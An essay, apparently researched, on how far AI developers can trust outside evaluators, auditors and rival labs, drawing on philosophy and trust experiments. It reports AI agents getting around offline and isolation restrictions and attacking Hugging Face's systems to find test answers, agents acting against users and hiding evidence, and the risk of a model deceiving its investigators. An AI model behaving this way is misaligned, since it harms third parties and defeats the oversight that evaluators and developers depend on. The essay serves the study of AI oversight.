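# How Far AI Developers Should Trust External Auditors and Rival Labs

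## The developers, evaluators and rivals involved

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Such a company knows far more about its models than anyone else because it has their weights (the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model), its training records, and experience with versions the public has never seen. An outsider who wants to know whether a model is dangerous has to take the developer's word or get some of this material from the developer. A small field of outside testers has developed in response since 2023. In 2026 the largest developers promised to give such testers more access, and some began discussing slowing down together, which would require them to rely on one another's promises.

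A developer has to decide what to entrust to outsiders, such as its weights, an unreleased model, or its engineers' candid opinions of their own safety work. It also has to decide how much to believe what outsiders tell it, such as an evaluator's finding that a model is safe enough to release or a competitor's claim that it has stopped a training run. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. A team of biologists may keep everything it learns confidential but miss a danger because it had only four days to examine the model. A rival's engineers may be the people best able to judge a model and also the ones its developer is least willing to give the weights to.

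Customers, governments and people who have never used a chatbot also rely on the test results. They see little of the evidence themselves, so if a developer relies on a weak test, they do too.

### The organisations

The best-known outside tester is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out substantial tasks on their own, including alarming ones such as mounting a cyberattack or resisting shutdown. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. Developers took part in twelve of them. METR did the other three alone, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). Anyone can download those models, so METR didn't need permission to test them. When a company keeps a model's weights private, it decides who tests the model before release. METR takes no payment for its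 evaluations but accepts free use of the developers' models.

Other nonprofits are more specialised. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, and Redwood Research studies how people might lose control of AI systems. Commercial firms do similar work for a fee. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. AFP reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

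Britain's AI Security Institute tests AI models, and the European Union's AI Office oversees the AI Act's rules for them. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days before launch to review powerful new models for national security risks, under a framework that Fortune (2026) described as voluntary. Governments can bring knowledge that private testers lack. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers may not have the data or expertise to test for dangers in classified fields.

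Competing labs already deal with each other in places such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have also run safety tests on each other's models. A competitor is still an odd party to trust, because it has the expertise that nonprofits struggle to hire but also gains more than anyone from a leaked secret or a promise that only the other side keeps.

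### Evaluations, audits and investigations

In an evaluation, the evaluator gives a model questions or tasks and studies what it does. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, in hacking or biology for example. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a developer may respond to a worrying result by adding safeguards, disclosing the behaviour or postponing the release.

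For an evaluation, the developer mainly provides access to the model, and the amount of access varies. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access includes the weights and the model's internal activity as it runs. Between the two, a developer can show the raw chain of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. The evaluator can then notice when a model gives a harmless answer for a worrying reason. Some evaluators also ask to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on a task they choose, because a little extra training may greatly improve its performance.

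Time matters as much as access. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio cut back the scope of its work and in the end got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard adopted by several evaluation organisations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Even with more time, evaluators can observe only how a model behaves in the test, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to make sure the results reveal much about its behaviour in other settings. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, nevertheless counts such results among the best evidence on safety that the industry has. Both views can be right because there is little other evidence.

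An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, using information that is not public. Suppose a lab writes that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps). An evaluator might test the agent, while an auditor would examine the company by asking for the monitoring records, interviewing the people who answer the alerts, and comparing their practice with the lab's claim.

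The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessment does not cover auditing in the broad sense, but the work it classes as "confirmation" comes close. An assessor may rerun the developer's own tests to see whether the results repeat. The assessor may also ask whether a test measures the right thing, since a quiz about pathogens might show general knowledge of microbiology and little about the ability to build a weapon. In a broader review, the assessor checks the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough, looking for gaps such as treating a lack of evidence for a risk as evidence that the risk doesn't exist. The forum admits that this broader review has a weakness, because documents describe how people designed a safeguard, which may not be how it performs under stress.

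In this kind of review, the developer provides documents and staff time. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version as confidential, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. These reviews resemble audits in most respects, but their stated standard is weak because frontier AI has few agreed rules like the accounting rules that a financial auditor checks a company's books against.

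METR wants developers to log cases in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst of them in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. As The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were running and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause in how the developer trained the models. METR asks that outside experts be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, which is more access than most evaluations or audits require.

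The best-known investigation so far took place in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research. They had too many records to read by hand in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the hacking. The reliability of their findings therefore depends partly on the reliability of that model. They noticed no case of the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught it, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

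### How the matter became pressing

In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic let METR, then a team within the Alignment Research Center, test early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. METR called the work research collaborations, or informal pilots of what an audit might involve, and later asked people not to treat it as an audit, as some had. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. Nobody had formally committed to letting the results influence a release decision. With GPT-4, the team could not fine-tune the model and never saw the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment of the released model's risky capabilities would require both fine-tuning and access to the final version.

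Three years later the labs were sharing much more. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and a large amount of non-public information to METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents hid evidence of what they had done.

The incident that drew in the wider public came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, chiefly one it had built for internal research. OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and most of them apart from one another. They got around both restrictions and searched for the answers to their test on the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked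 Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI system. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The case shows that a developer can hold every record and still not know what its models are doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams had noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, and that the leaders who handled an earlier security alert had not understood what it meant.

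Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in September with a plan for the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, and to slow the growth of its models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Amodei committed Anthropic at once to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer long-term with employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. The nearest precedent he cited was banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. By mid-October, six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

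The plan also links outside auditing to competition between labs. A lab that slows down alone loses ground, and it cannot check whether its competitors have slowed down too. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key step in verifying any commitment about pace without relying on the company's own word. If the plan worked, rival labs would also rely on the findings of the evaluator inside each lab.

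On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary, though Trump described it as morally binding, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The outsider is to assess whether the controls operate as intended, which is an audit, although the signatories wrote "auditor or evaluator" as though the two were interchangeable. According to the text carried in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the controls and audits would give each company, its customers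 and the public confidence in the technology.

The accord had no dates until early December, when the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Because the standards are internal, an auditor who uses them will be checking a company against its own rules. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had called for legislation on testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

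## What it means to trust an organisation

Once the six companies in the White House accord hire their auditors, each will rely on an outsider to work carefully and keep what it sees confidential. Relying on someone means acting on the expectation that they will behave in a certain way, whatever their reason. The reason still matters, because it affects how long the behaviour will last. An auditor who keeps secrets only for fear of a lawsuit may talk once the contract has expired.

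### Reliance, trust and assurance

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trust from mere reliance. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, which leaves a person open to betrayal. She gives the example of a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there because they expect new security guards to scare poisoners off, but they are then relying on other people's fear and no longer trust them. Similarly, Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

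Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability" to ill will that is possible but not expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that one must rely on the other party's competence. Trust is therefore reliance that leaves one open to harm and rests on the other party's competence and commitment. Commitment involves less feeling than goodwill, and a company can have it more easily.

Assurance is confidence that rests on incentives, penalties or checks and doesn't require belief in the other party's goodwill. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) describes it as the perception that a partner's incentives will lead it to cooperate. The paper treats trust as a bias in how people judge a partner when their information is incomplete. Someone who can see that cheating would ruin the partner has little need for trust in this sense.

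Suppose a lab lends an unreleased model to an evaluator for a month of biology tests. The lab could keep the model on its own servers, log every query and write a heavy penalty for leaks into the contract. These measures would give it assurance, even if it disliked the evaluator. Or it could copy the weights onto the evaluator's machines and accept a promise to delete them afterwards. This takes trust, because the lab has no good way to verify that nobody kept a second copy. In smaller matters, the lab may merely rely on the evaluator. If the evaluator has always finished its reports on a Friday, the lab may plan a launch around that habit. It will be annoyed if a report arrives on Monday, but the evaluator won't have betrayed it.

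Real arrangements usually combine assurance with trust. The METR staff at Anthropic use company hardware, which gives Anthropic some assurance about its files, but not about what the staff remember from conversations in the corridor.

Scholars disagree about whether monitoring is compatible with trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, in the expectation that they will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. A lab that logs and restricts everything an evaluator does therefore does not trust it by the encyclopedia's definition. By the paper's definition, the lab can keep its logs and still trust the evaluator,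 provided it would have worked with the evaluator without them. The paper's definition seems the better test for labs, which may log an outsider's work only because they log everyone's.

Cooperation is poor evidence of trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate without trusting each other when a third party would punish cheating, or when the other side's motives already lead it to do what they want. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, but that doesn't show that they trust each other.

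Assurance lasts only as long as the incentives behind it, and it can tie a company to the partners it already has power over. Yamagishi and Yamagishi argue that people commonly deal with uncertainty by committing to a particular partner. Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe also found this pattern in experiments, in *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*. The commitment becomes a liability as opportunities outside it improve, and trust helps people to leave. A lab that stays with one evaluator because it knows how to punish that evaluator may never find the team that understands a new kind of risk.

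No contract can remove the need for trust altogether, because an evaluator has to use its judgment. Baier describes trust as letting someone look after a thing one cares about, with some freedom to decide how. Patients let a surgeon decide what needs doing, and a negligent surgeon can pass off the result as an honest decision that turned out badly. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to decide which records to read themselves and which to leave to a model. Someone lazier could have skipped the awkward records and truthfully reported seeing nothing worse, and a reader could not have told that report from a careful one.

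An outsider can also fail by doing too much. Baier's example is a well-meaning babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple. A biology evaluator that used its access to study how the lab trains its models would also be overstepping, even if it hoped to help.

### Can anyone trust a company?

Baier counts firms and nations, as "artificial" persons, among those one can trust. She mentions this only in passing, and it isn't obviously right. If trust depends on goodwill, it is hard to see where in a company the goodwill would be. Individual employees may have it, but they may also resign or be overruled by the people who set the launch date. A company's knowledge is scattered too. One team at OpenAI noticed forbidden activity by the company's agents before the attack on Hugging Face, but anyone who had trusted the company as a whole to notice it would have been wrong.

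The economist Oliver Williamson objected on different grounds, arguing that business runs on calculation. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, Williamson (1993) discussed a loan that the sociologist James Coleman had used as a model case of trust. Coleman's earlier essay, *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, tells the story. One Friday afternoon a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The manager at Hambros sent a telex to a Dutch bank, and the yard had its money within three minutes, although nobody had signed anything.

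Coleman described a banker's loan to a shipowner as an act of trust. Williamson attributed it to calculation, since the bank knew this customer better than its competitors did and had the best prospect of his future business. *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* (Cohen, 2014) sets out Williamson's argument that if the calculation explains the loan, the word "trust" adds nothing and may mislead people into thinking that something warmer was at work. Williamson went on to call calculative trust "a contradiction in terms". He kept the word for personal relationships, in which people do not monitor each other, are inclined to forgive, and treat the relationship as a whole instead of assessing each part separately. A lab that lends out a model under a non-disclosure agreement would not come close to meeting this definition of trust.

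The political theorist Russell Hardin took nearly the opposite view in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), where he based trust on interests. He says that I trust you when I think you want our relationship to continue and therefore have your own reasons to take my interests seriously. In his phrase, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests." This fits an evaluator rather well, because an evaluator that hopes for access to a developer's future models has good reason to keep the developer's secrets.

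Whether that counts as trust is a separate question. In *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, Farrell reports the philosopher Lawrence Becker's view that trust of Hardin's kind is ultimately no different from knowledge and power. Farrell thinks this oversimplifies considerably. An evaluator that values working with a lab differs at least somewhat from a thief who fears its guards. But the evaluator's motive depends on the relationship continuing. If the lab hires someone else, or a rival buys the evaluator, the motive disappears but the evaluator's staff still know the lab's secrets. For a company deciding what to share, this puts Hardin's trust closer to assurance. Williamson's warning is useful even to people who reject his vocabulary, because a manager who mistakes an incentive for a commitment will not think to reassess when the incentive changes.

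Cohen offers a way out that I think does better than either, if one reads the "I" of any trusting party as a company's.

Cohen separates why someone trusts from what trusting is. A lab may choose an evaluator by calculation and then rely on its word. On this account, A trusts B to do something when A relies on B's commitment to do it and expects that commitment to have some influence on B's decision. Commitments can be explicit, like a promise, or come with a role, as a doctor's do. Contracts and penalties that could force B to act are not part of trust, but a single deal can combine them with trust. For example, a lab might use a contract to protect its weights and trust the evaluator to test the model thoroughly.

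This version of trust suits organisations because they can make commitments without having feelings. Townley and Garfield, in *Public Trust* (2013), likewise argue that trust extends to institutions and to the people who hold important roles in them. The White House accord, which has no penalties for breaking it, shows how such trust might work. A lab trusts a rival if it expects the rival to honour the accord because the rival signed it, but has assurance if it expects this because Congress might otherwise pass a law. An onlooker would see no difference between the two, as Cohen observes of trust and bets between firms.

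One can trust a company, but only in a limited sense. A company's commitment means little unless the people with the power to break it know about it and treat it as a reason to act as promised. It is not enough for the safety team to know about a promise if the people who schedule training runs do not. It is also easy to confuse trust in a company with trust in someone who works there. Mayer and colleagues built their model for one individual trusting another, and warned that scholars who don't specify the parties tend to shift from one level of analysis to another. A lab's head of safety may have excellent reasons to trust a particular researcher at METR, but the lab can no longer rely on those reasons in its dealings with METR once that researcher leaves.

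### Trusting someone to do one thing and not another

Trust involves three things: A trusts B to do X or, in Baier's version, A trusts B with some valued thing C. The question "Does Anthropic trust METR?" is incomplete because it leaves out the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* records the philosopher Karen Jones's objection that this account omits a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. Her objection matters less for companies because their dealings with evaluators and rivals mostly concern particular files, tests and promises.

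Mayer and colleagues identify three qualities that make someone worth trusting, and each can vary without the others.

Ability is the skill to do a particular job, and it does not carry over from one field to another. An evaluator may be very good at testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen but bad at defending its own computers against a foreign intelligence service. A lab could reasonably trust that evaluator's findings but refuse to send it the model's weights.

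Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. A firm that consistently pursues profit at any cost lacks integrity in this sense unless its partner accepts that principle. Similarly, suppose an evaluator believes in publishing each danger as soon as it finds one, but the lab wants time to fix the danger first. Even if the evaluator acts scrupulously, the lab will feel betrayed unless the two had agreed beforehand when to publish.

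Benevolence is the wish to do the trusting party good for reasons other than profit. Mayer and colleagues illustrate it with a manager who tries to protect an employee from the consequences of a mistake. Although this is welcome in a mentor, it is dangerous in an evaluator because the public needs to hear about the lab's mistakes. Mayer and colleagues say that a perceived lack of any one of the three qualities can undermine trust, but an evaluator with great ability and integrity and no particular fondness for the lab would serve everyone better than one that is loyal to it.

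Rivals have little benevolence towards each other, so trust between them has to rest on the other qualities. A lab may well believe a competitor's report of a security flaw in software that both companies use, because the competitor's engineers know the subject and the lab can look for the flaw itself. The lab would be rash to put as much trust in the same competitor's promise to wait six months before training a larger model, since the competitor would gain from breaking it and the lab might never find out. Repeated dealings can change that incentive, but a good record on security reports still isn't evidence that the competitor will keep its promise to wait.

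### How likely is likely enough?

Nobody can be certain that another party will keep its word, so a company needs some idea of how much doubt it can afford. Coleman treats the decision as a bet with three quantities. G is the gain if the other party honours the trust, L is the loss if it does not, and p is the probability that it will. Both G and L are differences from what would happen if the company did not trust at all. The bet pays on average when the expected gain is greater than the expected loss:

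p × G > (1 − p) × L

Coleman writes this as a comparison of ratios, in which p/(1 − p) must exceed L/G. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > L / (L + G)

Suppose a lab would gain 10 units if an evaluator tested its model and kept the weights safe, but would lose 90 if the weights leaked. Lending the weights is worthwhile on average only if p, the probability that the evaluator keeps them safe, exceeds 90/100, or 0.9. If the lab thinks p is 0.8, it should refuse, because it would lose 10 units on average (a gain of 8 less a loss of 18).

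Now suppose the lab keeps the weights and lets the evaluator use the model through a restricted connection, so that the worst leak would mean a loss of only 10. The threshold falls to 10/20, or 0.5. With the same evaluator and the same 80%, the lab now has an expected gain of 6. The gain comes from limiting the harm the evaluator could do, not from learning anything new about its character.

The example holds G at 10, which is optimistic because an evaluator with less access will usually learn less. If the restrictions cut the gain to 5, the threshold goes back up to about 0.67. If they cut it to just over 1, the threshold returns to 0.9 and the lab has gained nothing by restricting access.

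Reducing L, the possible loss, is attractive partly because p, the chance that the trusted party proves trustworthy, is hard to know. Coleman notes that the chance of repayment is also the main unknown in banking, and that bankers collect information so that their estimate clearly favours lending or refusing. Labs have few cases to learn from. An evaluator with an 80% chance of avoiding a leak on each job would still have about a one-in-ten chance of completing ten jobs without a leak, so ten clean jobs are weak evidence that p is above 0.9.

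Reputation can make the evidence for trusting an organisation look stronger than it is. Coleman recalls the sociology department at Columbia University in the early 1950s, where professors had little contact with graduate students and based their opinions of them on what other professors thought. A student's standing would climb as each professor took the others' praise as independent support, then collapse when one of them saw the student's actual work. There are few frontier labs, and if each hires an evaluator because the others have, their agreement will provide little evidence that the evaluator can be trusted.

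The formula also assumes a company that doesn't mind risk and can absorb a loss. Stolen weights cannot be recalled, so a cautious lab would want p to be some margin above the threshold. The reason p is high makes no difference to the formula, so a fear of lawsuits counts as much as a sincere promise. Williamson disliked calling this trust for that reason, but it makes the threshold useful for every kind of reliance.

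### When other people bear the loss

The banker in Coleman's example was risking Hambros's money. A lab that relies on an evaluator often risks other people's safety as well as money, so if its trust is misplaced, the lab will bear only part of the loss.

Suppose a lab must decide whether to release a model that an evaluator has found safe. Releasing on schedule is worth 10 to the lab if the finding is right. If the evaluator has missed a danger, the lab expects to lose 10 in fines and lost customers. Counting only its own gains and losses, the lab should release the model if the probability that the finding is right is above 0.5. But if people outside the company would also lose 190 from a missed danger, the total loss is 200, and the threshold rises to 200/210, or about 0.95. At any probability between 0.5 and 0.95, the lab can expect to benefit from the release, even though the expected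 losses to everyone affected outweigh the gains.

Outsiders may also gain from the release, and the calculation has to include their gains. If customers would benefit by 40, the total gain is 50 and the threshold drops to 0.8, which is still far above the lab's own figure. Counting everyone raises the threshold whenever the ratio of possible loss to possible gain is higher for outsiders than for the company.

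Counting the public's interests can also lower the threshold. In the earlier case, the lab stood to gain 10 from testing and lose 90 from a leak. If all 90 came from lost trade secrets, and the tests were worth 80 to the public because they might catch a danger, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. A lab that considers only its own interests may therefore share too little with evaluators and then rely too heavily on a reassuring result. Leaked weights are a harder case because criminals could use them, and the public's losses would then raise the threshold again.

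The total gain or loss does not settle whether the bet is fair, because the customers who gain 40 may not be the people who lose 190. In Baier's account, the trusting party accepts its vulnerability, but someone who has never used a chatbot has not accepted any.

What whoever vouches for the model stands to lose also matters. Coleman distinguishes advisers, who lose only their credibility if their advice is wrong, from guarantors, who lose resources. Hambros was a guarantor, since it would have owed the Dutch bank £200,000 if the shipowner had not paid. An evaluator that reports its findings and promises no compensation is an adviser. A bad mistake may damage its reputation, but the evaluator will not compensate the people harmed by the model.

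More trust between labs and evaluators would not necessarily help those people either. Baier points out that exploitation and conspiracy thrive on trust as much as justice does. In her Tanner Lectures, she observes that members of a death squad may be wholly trustworthy to one another, and concludes that one should first check what the trust is for. The non-disclosure agreements behind METR's 2023 pilots are a milder example. If METR had found something alarming, it could have kept its word to the labs only by withholding the finding from everyone else.

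## Where reasoning from trust within human groups breaks down

Much of the trust between labs and evaluators began as trust between colleagues. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, used to work at OpenAI and at DeepMind, now Google's AI lab. Paul Christiano, who directed the Alignment Research Center when METR was a team there, had also worked at OpenAI, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. A manager deciding whether METR may see an unreleased model may therefore be deciding about former colleagues, and she will probably judge METR as she judges them. Judging this way works well among colleagues, but for reasons that mostly don't hold between companies.

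### How a group keeps its members honest

A dozen climbers who meet at the same cliff every weekend might think of themselves as a club and so expect each other to look out for one another. If one of them holds a rope carelessly on Saturday, even the members who stayed home will have heard about it by the time he needs a partner on Sunday. He will feel ashamed, and if he does it again, nobody will climb with him. The climbers also take turns holding the rope, so whoever holds it in the morning will depend on someone else to hold it in the afternoon.

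Hardly any of this requires the climbers to be unusually good people. Gossip, the threat of exclusion, and taking turns on the rope all give them assurance. The sense of belonging is closer to trust. Psychologists can study it separately by using strangers with no shared history or mutual friends.

In *Group-Based Trust in Strangers* (Foddy, Platow and Yamagishi, 2009), participants chose between two gifts of money without knowing the amounts. One was from a stranger in their own group (the same university or the same major), and the other was from a stranger outside it. Both strangers had the same sum and complete control over how to divide it. Participants strongly preferred the stranger from their own group, even when that group had the worse reputation.

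*What Might Make You Trust a Stranger?* (Baxter, 2009) explains that participants stopped preferring strangers from their own group, and chose by stereotype, when they believed the stranger did not know which group they belonged to. They had preferred fellow members because they expected to be recognised and treated well, not because they thought those members were better people. That expectation is of little use to a lab choosing an evaluator, because the lab needs a thorough test and favourable treatment might make the test less thorough. The experiment also suggests that people may ignore what they know about a group's quality once they feel they belong to it.

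Psychologists who pooled many experiments found that people cooperate modestly more with their own group than with outsiders, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). If cooperation follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person dealing with a fellow member will be more cooperative than one dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the group made no difference. The effect is larger (0.42) in social dilemmas, where each player's result depends on what the others do. It is smaller (0.19) in situations such as dictator games, where one player decides how much to give and the other can do nothing in return. The effect is also larger when both players know that they share a group than when only one does.

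This fits the idea that people are generous within a group partly because they expect generosity in return and care about their reputation there. When they can't get anything in return, less than half of the effect remains.

### When both parties are groups

Companies deal with each other as groups, and groups tend to behave worse than their members do. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons between individuals dealing with individuals and groups dealing with groups, all in situations where the two sides had some reason to cooperate and some reason to compete. The groups were generally more competitive. The paper starts from the view that groups feel more fear that the other side will exploit them and more greed for what they could win by exploiting it.

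Kugler, Bornstein and colleagues measured trust more directly in *Trust between individuals and groups* (2007). In their game, a sender receives some money and may pass any part of it to a responder. The experimenter triples whatever the sender passes on, and the responder may return any amount. If the sender passes on 10, the responder has 30, and the sender profits only if more than 10 comes back. Either an individual or a group of three played each role, and the experiment covered all four combinations. Group members talked face to face and agreed on a decision.

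Groups sent less than individuals did and expected less back. They more often sent nothing, especially when the responder was another group. But as responders, groups returned on average the same fraction as individuals. Kugler and colleagues concluded that groups are less trusting but just as trustworthy.

The second half of that conclusion is less secure. In another version of the game, groups that decided by consensus trusted other groups about as much as individuals trusted individuals, but returned significantly less. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviewed 25 years of research comparing groups with individuals in the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and several other games. It found that groups fairly consistently come closer than individuals to the rational, selfish player of game theory. Self-interested groups can also leave their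 own members worse off, according to Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?* (2012), which summarises work by the economists Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter.

A group of three people in a laboratory is very different from a company with lawyers and shareholders, so these results can't predict how much of a promise an AI developer will keep. But they do undermine the common assumption that a group of decent people will act about as decently as each of them would alone.

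### "We know these people"

A lab's safety team might argue for relying on an evaluator, or an evaluator for relying on a lab, roughly as follows:

1. We know these people, and they are honest and good at their work.
2. They want what we want.
3. Their organisation will do what they would do.
4. If something were wrong, we would notice.
5. Losing our good opinion would cost them more than they could gain by letting us down.
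6. If we turn out to be mistaken, the people who suffer will be people in our own circle.

So we can rely on their organisation.

People who say they know their colleagues are often right. After years of working with someone, they have seen whether that person checks results and admits mistakes, and few outsiders can learn as much from a CV. But they only know how the person has acted in situations that have come up. A researcher who was scrupulous about a paper may never have had to tell a chief executive to postpone a launch.

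Shared aims are more complicated. In *Can You Trust the Good Guys?*, Fehrler and Kosfeld (2013) asked 190 people in Zurich whether they strongly identified with the goals of the World Wildlife Fund or Amnesty International, then had them play trust games. In the games where players knew only one another's taste in painters, supporters of the two charities returned about 1.23 points for each point sent to them, and everyone else returned about 0.88. The sender breaks even at 1, so senders gained by trusting supporters and lost by trusting the others.

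In other games the players knew which charity, if any, the other person supported. WWF supporters returned 1.02 per point to fellow supporters but 0.50 to people who supported neither charity. For Amnesty supporters the figures were 1.20 and 0.69. People who supported neither charity returned 0.70 to everyone. They also sent more to the charities' supporters than to one another, presumably because they thought supporters were better people, but did not get a higher rate of return from them.

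A shared mission therefore seems to make people trustworthy, but mainly towards those who share it or whose loyalties they don't know. An evaluator and a lab's safety team who both worry about AI catastrophe may have good reason to trust each other, but a hospital that buys the lab's model can't assume it will get the same treatment.

People with the same aims also tend to look for the same dangers. If a lab's safety team and its evaluator learned the subject from the same colleagues, both may test carefully for deception but neglect, say, how a model affects people with mental illness. Two reassuring reports from such teams are weaker evidence than two from teams that think differently. There are also few teams available. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers had done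 68% of the evaluations themselves, and the same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly across developers.

The weakest step in the argument is from trusting the people to trusting their organisation. People leave, and an organisation's purposes can change even if they stay. Apollo Research, an evaluator known for testing whether models scheme against their users, announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose. Two of its co-founders had already left for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public and has since done so, which gives it owners who have never met its safety staff. These changes are not necessarily for the worse, but someone who trusted Apollo or Anthropic in 2024 because a friend worked there was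 trusting an organisation that has since changed in ways the friend may not have controlled.

Even if nobody leaves, the laboratory results give some reason to expect a company to act more selfishly than its employees would individually. A head of safety may sincerely promise to share the next model early, then find that eight colleagues each have a sensible reason to wait until after the launch.

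A friend might notice that something was wrong if it showed in someone's face, but in a company the trouble may be in the records of a team that the friend has never met, as it was at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. The friend may also have promised not to talk. Barnes has said that when she left OpenAI she signed an agreement not to disparage the company. She assumed from the start that the clause wasn't meant to be read strictly, because a strict reading would be absurd, and lawyers later told her that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Still, an acquaintance who hears no complaints from a former employee can't tell whether the employee has none or has agreed not to voice them.

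Misplaced trust is even harder to notice when judging whether a model is safe. People have a lifetime of practice reading each other, and someone who lies may hesitate or tell one friend something that another knows is false. A model can write just as fluently when it is wrong or deceptive, and it has no friends who could compare what it told them. People may become more confident in a model as they talk to it more, without gaining any evidence that it is safe.

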